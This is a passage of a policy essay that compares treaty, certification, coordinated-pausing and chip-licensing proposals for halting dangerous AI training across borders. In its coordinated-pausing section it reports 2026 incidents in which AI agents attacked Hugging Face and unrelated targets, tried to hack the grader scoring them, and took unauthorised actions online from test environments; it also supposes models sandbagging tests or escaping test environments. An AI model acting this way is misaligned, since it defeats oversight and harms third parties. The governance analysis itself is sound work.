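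A numerical limit gives governments little to argue about, but they may have almost no time to act on it. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents working at full speed would cross the Danger Threshold in about ten seconds and the Moratorium Threshold in under three hours, too fast for a minister to deliberate usefully. Either the operator would need software that ends the run at the limit, or the government would have to learn of the planned run and refuse it before it began.

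The same ban covers deploying, transferring, possessing and using systems above the threshold, whether civilian or military, so it reaches further than the MIRI draft's power to pause training. The emergency plans may include withdrawing a model's application programming interface, through which customers' software uses the model. A government could use that method against an agent like the one that entered the Australian health portal. Read literally, the ban would also outlaw every existing model above the threshold, including those with published weights that no government can recall.

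Miotti and Wasil add a ban on human-level AI and superintelligence, however much computing went into them. They define human-level AI as AI that performs at a human level in "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", without naming the tasks or a test. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a model qualifies, and the treaty does not appoint anyone to settle this quickly. Better algorithms also weaken the numerical thresholds, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Members would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, but Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommend reviewing thresholds every couple of months.

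The conditional treaty would use computing power only to decide which models the institutes examine. The institutes would set the threshold and test models above it during development, at intervals they approve, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, that finding would trigger a pause. They could therefore catch a dangerous model even if it had used no more computing power than a harmless one.

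However, two neighbouring sentences in the proposal imply different defaults. One requires the institutes to be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which implies that a developer cannot continue while they are unsure. The next calls for a pause once they "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which implies that the developer can continue until then. If the institutes remain unsure, the choice between these defaults could decide whether the model finishes training.

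Doubtful cases would be common. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, another researcher in the review, notes that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because a model can answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He recommends tests persuasive enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts with such a task. Organising a trial would take much longer than a consultation deadline of a few days. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give positive evidence of safety, although they concede that nobody can yet fully explain how these systems reach their conclusions.

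*A Narrow Path* also restricts some kinds of AI work, including using AI systems to improve other AI systems. Readers of the authors' summary thought this was too broad. The authors replied that it covers only "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation, and not human-written software. One reader then asked whether that would still include nearly every useful AI system, such as ChatGPT, because optimisation produces their weights. Governments would soon learn to ignore a trigger that ordinary products set off, so it would be hard to use as a warning between them.

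Under the certification plan, a national regulator can act when a company or data centre breaks its licence conditions, and the IAIO can withdraw a country's certificate when the country no longer meets the standards. Only licensing applies to individual training runs. A frontier model needs a licence before training, so a regulator with doubts can withhold it rather than find grounds for an emergency order later.

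### Who must act, and how quickly

The provisions that come closest to a stop power contain no deadline in hours or days.

| Proposal | Operative words | Who must act | Deadline for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | "swiftly detect and halt dangerous artificial intelligence development" | Each member state | None |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | "states parties should ensure its development is paused" | Member states, after the institutes' finding | None |
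| Certification plan | "penalties and potential loss of license" for data centres | National regulators | None |

The compute-cap treaty requires each government to demonstrate that it can act, but the duty to act comes from the treaty's general prohibitions. For a project below the FLOP limit, the government would first have to accept that the system was one of the "highly dangerous" ones the treaty also bans. But members must test their emergency plans at regular intervals, and those tests could save more time than stricter wording would. A drill would show which official can sign the order, whether the operator answers at night, how long a large cluster takes to shut down, and whether the government lacks a legal power it would need in an emergency.

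In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues say the network of institutes would have "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions make member states ultimately responsible for pausing it. An institute's finding would not bind a laboratory by itself, so a government would still have to decide how to respond and issue a domestic order. The provisions are also worded as recommendations, using "should" where a treaty would normally use "shall". When a reader of the earlier post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* asked for draft treaty language, the proposers replied that none was public yet and that they were preparing a paper. That paper lists provisions but does not draft them as treaty articles.

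A regulator of the kind ControlAI describes could issue the order itself under national law, so there would be few steps between a finding and a halt, provided the regulator was free to act. *A Narrow Path* calls for "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* questions whether a regulator would have that independence, citing Chinese cases from technology regulation, financial oversight and energy policy. The objection is serious because political leaders want to control decisions such as a stop order against a national champion. A treaty can require a government to appoint an independent regulator, but if the regulator declined to act, foreign partners would find it hard to tell whether it was following the evidence or instructions.

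One reader of the summary of *A Narrow Path* understood the plan to leave a kill switch with the developer or its computing provider, at least until suitable hardware controls were common. The reader feared that either would hesitate to use it because a shutdown would be expensive for them, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. Compensation could make false alarms more tolerable to companies, but it might also make the regulator hesitate unless the state paid the damages.

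Trager and colleagues would leave contact with companies to national regulators, partly because they could respond quickly to violations without giving an international organisation access to laboratory secrets. A licensed data centre could not serve an unlicensed project, so if a project lost its licence, the operator would have to cut off the computation, without another state's help. The plan mentions penalties for operators that disobey but not how soon they must end a run already under way. Its clearest timetable is for the negotiations, with a suggested six months after a summit to design the organisation.

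### Who could block a stop

No member has a veto under the compute-cap treaty because no common body votes on a halt. A reluctant government can deny that the trigger has occurred. The others may report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. They may also seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose, so the accused government can draw out that choice. A member can leave with 6 months' notice, half the notice the MIRI draft requires, and the treaty does not require it to give up its chips first.

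Miotti and Wasil leave the design of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The agency would verify compliance, research advanced AI and adjust the thresholds, and it could lift the moratorium after compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Its voting rule would determine whether it had, in effect, the same vetoes as the MIRI draft. The convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would include a council for political decisions and a mechanism for adjudicating disputes. An adjudicator could overrule a government that denied an obvious trigger only if members had agreed to obey its rulings. A normal court case would also take longer than most training runs.

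The conditional treaty has no rule for disagreement among the institutes. If all of them had to agree, the institute in the developer's own country could block a finding. If one were enough, a rival's institute could stop a harmless project. A majority rule would avoid both problems, but the institutes in the majority might have little evidence of their own. Marta Ziosi and colleagues, on whom Scholefield and colleagues draw, expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdictions. The home institute would then control most of the evidence even without a veto. American and British institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is encouraging but does not show that a US laboratory would open its model to a Chinese institute.

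A government could also avoid a stop under the certification plan by taking a project under direct state authority. The plan covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under that authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues left military AI aside because they expected arms control to move more slowly, and in 2023 most frontier work was private. The exclusion may make the plan easier to adopt, but it leaves out the projects a government would defend most stubbornly. The compute-cap treaty and the conditional treaty both aim to include military systems.

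Certification decisions could also become political. The paper notes that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in restricting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ. It suggests reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while still giving other countries a voice. The United States and China would presumably hold such seats. If each could block decisions against itself, the IAIO would have the same central weakness as the MIRI draft. The paper leaves the IAIO's institutional form open, and the options include a UN body, an independent non-profit organisation and a public-private partnership.

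### A project that moves to another member state

Suppose French authorities refuse to license a training run and the company asks to carry it out at its data centre in Canada instead. A common licensing body would already have the file and could refuse again at once. A pause order that named the project rather than the building would still cover the run in Canada, but the members would have to arrange in advance for the order to have legal force there.

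With national licences, the Canadian regulator would make its own decision. It might reach a different one in good faith, because regulators can apply the same rules and still judge risk differently. Scholefield and colleagues think institutes would probably have to accept one another's test results, so the Canadian institute could start from the French findings without repeating the tests. Mutual recognition would go further by requiring Canadian authorities to carry out the French order without reassessing its merits.

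A middle course could follow the practice in export controls. Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy that prevents a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter after one country has refused. In the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, members agree to consult the country that refused before they approve essentially the same sale. Under a similar rule for training licences, Canada would have to ask France why it refused and withhold its own permission in the meantime. The rule would work best for refusals before training, because the project could not start during the consultation. If a run were already in progress, Canada would also have to suspend it while the two countries consulted.

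Under the certification plan, the company would need Canadian licences, and the data centre could not lawfully serve it without them. A company's licence would depend partly on documenting its past compliance, so the licensing process should reveal any violations in France. Small countries without the staff to check this could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. But if a certified country knowingly admitted a dangerous project, the main international remedy would be to review the whole country's certificate, which would be a slow and drastic response to one training run.

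National rules currently leave many gaps that developers could exploit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules for general-purpose AI address similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define which models their rules cover, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. Most of these jurisdictions would therefore need new law to adopt a common FLOP limit before their regulators could begin to honour one another's refusals.

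### States outside the agreement

None of the three designs gives a regulator legal power over projects in countries that have not joined. This limit would matter from the beginning, because several proposals could start with few members. The compute-cap treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, and Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a few countries if a broad agreement takes too long. Scholefield and colleagues, however, think the conditional treaty must include the United States and China to be effective.

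A common licensing body can refuse to help a country outside the agreement, but its licences have no force in that country. MAGIC's worldwide moratorium would still depend on the governments that signed it. National licensing has the same limit. The compute-cap treaty forbids members to transfer prohibited AI systems, which could prevent the sale of a dangerous model abroad. However, its operative articles do not ban selling chips to non-members. Scholefield and colleagues propose adding oversight of the hardware supply chain and using trade and a share of AI's benefits to attract signatories.

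The certification plan puts the most economic pressure on countries that stay outside. Members could ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to those countries. Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version in which a country must write these restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate. This version would probably take more political will to launch, but countries would not have to muster that will again each time they punished an offender. Trager and colleagues write that enforcement then "becomes the default outcome unless political capital is expended" to change the rules.

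The stronger version could shorten the kind of delay that followed the American chip controls, because members would have agreed on their response and made most of the necessary rules before a country lost its certificate. Like those controls, however, the restrictions would not stop a training run already in progress. The paper also acknowledges that software is harder to stop at a border than a machine.

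The pressure would be weakest against countries that the others depend on. The others could plausibly cut off a small state that imports its chips, but refusing American AI products could disrupt their own economies, and American laboratories would keep their domestic supply of hardware. The paper acknowledges a related danger, that if one important market left, others might abandon the compulsory restrictions too. The plan is more convincing as a way to keep lax countries from becoming refuges than as a way to halt a project in the United States or China.

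### The missing mirroring duty

The compute-cap treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the certification plan contain no express mirroring duty. Trager and colleagues use the word "mirroring" for a first step in which leading regulators help other countries build similar regulatory agencies, which could then make different decisions. The plan's compulsory trade restrictions are closer to a mirroring duty, because one finding by the IAIO would require every certified country to act. However, those countries would be copying a sanction against a state, which would not directly require any laboratory to stop training.

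Like the MIRI draft, the compute-cap treaty relies mainly on shared limits. These limits would miss some dangers, such as a new training method that produces dangerous abilities at small scale. A government that discovered such a danger would have to report what it had learned, and leaders would have a hotline for urgent threats. Each member also accepts a general responsibility to regulate developers whose activities could threaten global security. A government that received a warning would therefore be expected to act, but it could choose how and when.

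Keep the Future Human, an essay arguing for limits on advanced AI, includes a sample pause based on a bargain instead of a duty. The US government would ask companies based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips to stop new training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It would strongly encourage other governments to do the same and say it might lift its own pause if they refused. This needs no treaty, so it could begin quickly. A foreign government that fears an American lead more than it values its own project would have a reason to join, but one that expects to win the race could refuse and treat even a brief American pause as a gain. After a refusal, both countries may resume training by default, even if the danger that prompted the pause is real.

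*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would give significant capabilities to monitor and halt dangerous AI development worldwide to both an international organisation that controls computing resources and every participating country. A government that could halt a foreign project directly would avoid the most persistent delay, which is waiting for the host state to issue a matching order. But one mistaken or self-interested government could also disrupt safe work abroad. States that could not accept a rival's veto over their projects are unlikely to let that rival halt them directly without strong safeguards against misuse.

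## Coordinated pausing among AI developers

Companies could agree to pause AI work together without waiting for a treaty between their governments. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which, if one developer's model fails a safety test, the others pause related work. This scheme comes closer to a mirroring duty than anything in the treaty drafts, although it would apply to companies instead of states.

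The scheme has five steps:

1. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related research and development.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put suitable safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach set safety thresholds.

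A model fails by showing the dangerous capability, for example by breaking into a protected computer network without help.

In theory, coordinated pausing can extend a halt to another country very quickly. One company notifies another directly, and the company that receives the notice can switch off its own machines. No foreign government has to make a decision or issue an order, the two steps that delayed the Dutch and Japanese chip controls. The process is fast only if the second company does what the scheme expects of it.

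### Four versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in what makes a company pause. The last column of the table shows how ordinary contract and regulatory law applies to each.

| Version | What makes a company pause | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Bad publicity |
| Agreement among developers | Its promise to the other companies | They can protest, or sue if the promise is a valid contract |
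| Shared auditor | Its promise to pause if any model the auditor tests fails | The same, with an outside finding as evidence |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Penalties from its own government |

Public pressure to pause can build within days when a danger is visible, but companies usually keep failed tests secret. If companies sign an agreement to pause, they have each other's promises to rely on, though a court would be too slow to enforce those promises in time. A shared auditor makes a refusal to pause harder to excuse, because the same outsider has tested every company's models.

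Only the legal requirement lets a public authority force a halt, and only in its own country. If American and French law each accepted a failed test in the other country as a trigger, a failure in one could force a halt in both without a new decision by either government. This would in effect be a mirroring duty, and both legislatures would have to pass it beforehand. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's longer plan puts international coordination first.

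### A failed test at company A

Suppose company A is in California, company B is in France, and both have accepted a shared auditor. Company A has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The tasks included hacking exercises. In a test, the model takes over a simulated hospital network without human help, which exceeds the agreed limit.

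A pauses its work on the model, and B and the other developers receive notice. None of the five steps requires anyone to tell a government, so the French authorities might hear of the danger only if B chose to inform them. A sensible agreement would require that they be notified too.

B then has to work out which of its three current projects count as "related", which depends on how the agreement defines that word.

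| B's project | Related if as large as A's model | Related if trained by A's method | Related if it might have the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Pauses | Continues | Pauses until tested |
| More training of an older model on hacking exercises, 10^24 FLOP | Continues | Pauses | Pauses until tested |
| Drug-discovery model, 10^25 FLOP | Continues | Continues | Continues |

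A rule based on size is easy to apply but misses the small project that most resembles A's. A rule based on method covers that project, but B could apply the rule only if A explained how it trained its model. That information is a trade secret and might show others how to reproduce the dangerous capability. A rule based on capability fits the danger best and reveals the least, because B needs to know only which test A's model failed, but it also stops the most work.

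The companies would need a common test, since their own measures may not be comparable. OpenAI has proposed tracking models' capabilities using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to the Chinese edition of a UA.News article on the company's plans.

B may resume work on its general model once the auditor has tested it and found it below the limit. If that model also fails, B must first add safeguards that meet the agreed threshold. A might stay paused for much longer. Each model is cleared separately because otherwise A could hold up B, a competitor, by working slowly on its own analysis.

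Finke examines the same difficulty for treaties. A condition for relaxing a limit should be unambiguous and reflect the true level of risk, but progress in safety research is hard to measure unambiguously. He expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the condition regardless of its purpose. B, for instance, might train its model to do badly on the hacking test without making it safer. Other actors may spend resources on prolonging a halt that is no longer needed. A fixed end date would avoid arguments over whether the condition had been met, but developers could use the wait to prepare to go faster afterwards.

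### False alarms and self-interested triggers

Coordinated pausing exposes each developer to the false alarms of all the others. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a safe model. A developer acting alone has about an 8% chance of at least one needless pause in a year. If every failure stops all six, each developer's chance rises to 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%.

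A second test would cut the chance of a confirmed false alarm to about 1% a year if its errors were independent of the first test's. In practice, two tests built on the same mistaken idea would tend to go wrong together. The other developers could pause when the notice arrived, and the pause would lapse after a week unless the auditor confirmed the result. They could then respond to a real alarm without waiting for confirmation, while a false alarm would stop work for a week.

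Of the four versions of coordinated pausing, the shared auditor is the best for settling disputes over evaluation results, because the companies have agreed in advance to accept its judgement. It is less useful for disputes between countries, since American and Chinese developers might be as reluctant to admit each other's auditors as each other's safety institutes. The auditor would also need to be independent enough of the companies that pay it for everyone to trust it.

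A company far behind its rivals might want to trigger a pause. It could train a cheap model on hacking exercises until the model failed the test, forcing the leaders to halt their most expensive training runs. The company would lose almost nothing by stopping work on its own model. The capability rule limits the damage, since the leaders could resume after passing a test, but a company could do the same thing again with another capability. An agreement could require the auditor to check whether the failed model was anywhere near as capable as the models whose training would be paused.

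Developers are probably more tempted to hide a failed test than to report one. A developer that reports a failure has to pause before its competitors do, and it alerts them to an advance they may not have made. A developer that stays quiet faces no consequences until someone finds out. Outside evaluators with permanent access to the company would make failures harder to hide, and would help more than a stricter duty to report.

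A trigger based only on test scores could also miss the kind of danger that alarmed companies most in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the "grader" that scored them. The warning sign was their conduct, which a score for hacking skill would not capture, and a score is unreliable if the model can alter it. Coordinated pausing would need a second trigger for serious incidents, with its own definition of "serious".

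### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later. The signatories were employees, so the letter did not bind their companies, although the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both took up the phrase "Pacing the Frontier" in September.

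Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. All of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each would lose ground by slowing down alone. Within weeks, however, two companies unilaterally paused some of their work.

The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that its pause in reinforcement learning for deployment lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic followed on 31 August, announcing a pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, attributes Anthropic's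 pause to agents that took unauthorised action on the internet from testing environments.

Anthropic paused after OpenAI did, but it was responding to its own incidents and had no duty to match OpenAI. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the Hugging Face incident). The third step of coordinated pausing rests on the same principle, which Amodei expressed as a moral obligation. Both pauses were partial and short, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept a long halt while its competitors continued.

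No incident prompted the third pause. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the disclosure the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied in January. It set this condition itself and also judges whether it has met it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research continues, which will make up some of the lost time.

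Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral". Competitors did not have to react. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. The releases show that Google kept competing for customers, but not whether it was also starting new training. The same account quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

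The closest example in 2026 of one company's problem holding back another came from US government action. After the several-week shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officials found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and divide the model into restricted tiers. Officials applied something like the capability rule to a second company, without any agreement between the two companies. Like the earlier shutdown, this episode did not test a halt to training or restrictions across national borders.

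### Agreements between rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a three-stage plan in September. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first stage, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that. The evaluators could become the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe. Under Amodei's plan, they would check commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, but they would have no power to order a pause.

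Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". One company may delay a model whenever it likes, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale* explains that competition law treats a joint decision by rivals differently, judging it more by its effect on the market than by its motive. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to reduce their combined output, which an agreement to pause does almost by definition.

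Competition lawyers disagree about whether safety would excuse a coordinated pause. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements that prevent catastrophes increase output and competition. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that support a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, and should have stressed joint safety protocols and presented later releases only as a consequence. On that reasoning, a pause tied to a failed test would be easier to defend than a general promise to go slower.

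The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could face the same objection if they all promised to resume on the same day with the same safeguards. A shared safety threshold would be legally safer if it were only a minimum and each company were free to stay paused for longer.

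On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in a proposed class action. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their evidence of an agreement looks weak. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* did not treat either his response or Altman's as a full endorsement of the plan. No court has found that an agreement existed, but the suit could still make company lawyers wary of the second and third versions of coordinated pausing.

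OpenAI had already asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be lawful (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new competitors (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for new laws or an exemption to begin (Finance.ua, *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*), which is plainly true if it pauses alone.

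Alaga and Schuett consider coordinated pausing promising but name competition law as a particular obstacle. Their version with a legal requirement to pause largely avoids this obstacle, since companies that obey a statute do not need an agreement with one another. But it gives up the scheme's main advantage, which is that companies could start without waiting for lawmakers. Amodei also complained about the wait for legislation, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and argued that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

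In November he asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model could help develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. A statutory wait would apply to every American frontier developer regardless of test results, so there would be no false alarms to dispute. But it would delay only one use of new models, and it would not stop a dangerous training run or bind developers in China. Finance.ua reports that China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, objected to the American companies' proposal, comparing it to a club that writes its rules before it announces the guest list.

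By early December 2026, no publicly known agreement between AI companies obliged one to pause when another did. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September, comes closest to a common commitment. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described it as companies policing themselves. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing that a company should prove its safeguards before moving to each higher level of capability. According to UA.News' Chinese edition, OpenAI's researchers still hoped the industry would agree on common safety rules, and the proposal did not explain what would happen to a company that broke them.

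## Chips that run only with several states' approval

Some researchers want to build the ability to halt AI projects into the chips themselves, because governments can ignore treaties and companies can break promises. A chip would run only while the governments that share control of it allowed it to. A government could stop a foreign project by withholding its permission, without any court or ministry in the other country having to act.

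In their notes on the MIRI draft treaty's withdrawal article, Scher and colleagues describe two ways to let other parties stop a country's AI chips from running, though the treaty requires neither. American and Chinese officials could install mutual killswitches in large chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut off the other's clusters. Alternatively, factories could build a lock into every new AI chip so that it runs only with continuing approval from several parties.

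The owner of a cluster can block the command that a killswitch needs, but a chip with an expiring licence stops if no renewal arrives, even when the owner blocks all messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers an expiring licence the only reliable remote off switch. A licence also suits a pause better, because governments could withhold a signature for two weeks and then sign again. Few would permanently disable a rival's data centres over a test result that might be wrong.

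### How a renewable licence works

ARIA, a British government research-funding agency, commissioned three papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In this design, a tamper-resistant enclosure holds the AI chip and a guarantee processor, which monitors the data going in and out and can block the chip from operating. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the chip.

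A licence would work in five steps:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of the approving governments in the guarantee processor. With a public key, the processor can check a government's digital signature but cannot forge one.
2. The operator requests a licence for a particular chip, with an expiry date.
3. Each government that agrees signs the licence.
4. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures, checks the date against its own clock and lets the chip run if there are enough.
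5. The operator requests a renewal before the licence expires. If too few governments sign, the chip stops on the expiry date.

The licence could cover all use of the chip or only certain work, such as very large training runs. Governments could also sign for individual runs, in which case the chip, instead of inspectors, would enforce dual approval.

When a licence expired, the chip could fall back on a short list of permitted uses, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset. Small clusters and models that governments had already approved might keep running. A government could then halt a training run without switching off a hospital's diagnostic software. Petrie and colleagues expect this fallback to be very hard to build, because nobody could reliably correct errors in the ruleset later.

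Licensing would remove the foreign state's decision and the domestic legal order from the six steps of cross-border enforcement, and would leave the operator no choice about complying. Verification would still take some work, because it is harder for a government to prove that it has not secretly issued a licence than for a chip to prove that it has received one. Detection would take as long as before unless the chips also reported what they were computing.

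### A seven-day licence with two signatures

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in Texas needs a new licence signed by both the United States and China at 00:00 every Monday. At noon on Wednesday, China learns that a model in training there has broken out of its test environment. China does not sign the renewal, and the cluster stops four and a half days later. The US government cannot prevent this, and China does not have to give a reason.

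If both governments signed at the last minute, a halt would take at most seven days, and three and a half on average. Operators would want them to sign earlier, since a lost message could otherwise shut them down. If the governments signed two days early, a halt would take between two and nine days, because they might already have signed the next licence when the danger became known.

Nine days is far less than the months that the Dutch and Japanese governments took to announce their chip controls. But at full speed a cluster of this size passes the MIRI limit in little more than a day. A one-day licence would keep it just below that limit, but each daily renewal would risk an accidental shutdown. If a danger can be expressed as a number, it would be better for the guarantee processor to count operations and block any that would take a run over the limit, which would stop the run without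 anyone having to notice it. Licences are more useful for dangers that nobody wrote into the rules beforehand.

How much faster licensing works than diplomacy depends mostly on how long each licence lasts. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often chips might have to install updated software. If licences also lasted three months, a dangerous project could keep running for nearly as long as the diplomacy they were meant to replace would take.

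In this example China's refusal stops only the chips in Texas. The governments could instead issue one licence for all the participating chips in both countries. If either government withheld its signature, American and Chinese projects would stop at the same moment, which would have the effect of a mirroring duty. It would also discourage frivolous refusals, because a government that halted its rival's projects would halt its own too.

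### A third signatory

Now suppose the European Union joins and any two of the three signatures are enough to keep the cluster in Texas running. No party can then stop the cluster by withholding its signature alone, and any two can protect it by signing.

| Signatures required | Who can keep the chips running | Who can halt them |
|---|---|---|
| Two of two | Both governments together | Either government |
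| Two of three | Any two governments | Any two governments |
| Three of three | All three together | Any one government |
| One of three | Any one government | All three together |

In general, if a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the chip.

Under the two-of-three rule, China could no longer halt the cluster by itself, and one missed signature would not stop it. China would need the EU to withhold its signature too, so a halt would again depend on another government's decision, but that decision would have a deadline. If the EU were still undecided when the licence expired, the cluster would have only the American signature and would stop. Under deemed consent, the EU's silence would instead count as permission.

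If chips need approval from any two of three governments, no single government can obstruct the others, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that two could join together to make demands of the third. For example, China and the EU might refuse to license American chips until American companies shared their models. If each chip had a separate licence, China and the EU could keep licensing each other's chips in the meantime.

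In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, shared rules expire unless governments renew them. All the approving governments must sign any change to the rules, but if they disagree, a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules. A single government therefore cannot shut the system down to extract concessions. If there are three or more approvers and a majority is enough to extend the rules, a single government also cannot quickly halt a dangerous project that the others want to continue.

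### A means of coercion

A government that can stop a rival's chips because of a dangerous model can also stop them during a trade dispute. Refusing approval would do more damage the more an economy relied on AI. Aarne and Petrie partly accept this. In one version of their plan, each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power. They don't expect blocs to do this regularly, but the possibility would help lagging countries negotiate for the leaders to slow down or share technology. A leading country would probably see that as a reason not to sign.

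One way to prevent coercion is to let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states. The chip would then stop only if all of them refused, but the United States could always license its own laboratories, and China could do the same. No signature rule avoids this trade-off, because a rival that can halt a project without the host government's agreement can also do so for bad reasons.

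Limiting what a refusal can stop would be more useful. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto to chips used for AI research and development, while chips that run finished models would remain usable under a baseline ruleset. A rival could then delay the next model but could not shut down services that banks and hospitals already use. This limit would make the veto much easier to accept, if engineers could build a reliable baseline ruleset.

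FlexHEGs could also report what chips were doing without being able to stop them. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on such reports would probably be more stable than one in which the hardware enforced the rules, provided that verification was enough to control the risks. They use a simple model of two equal rivals, in which staying in the agreement is worth 1 and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

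*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1,

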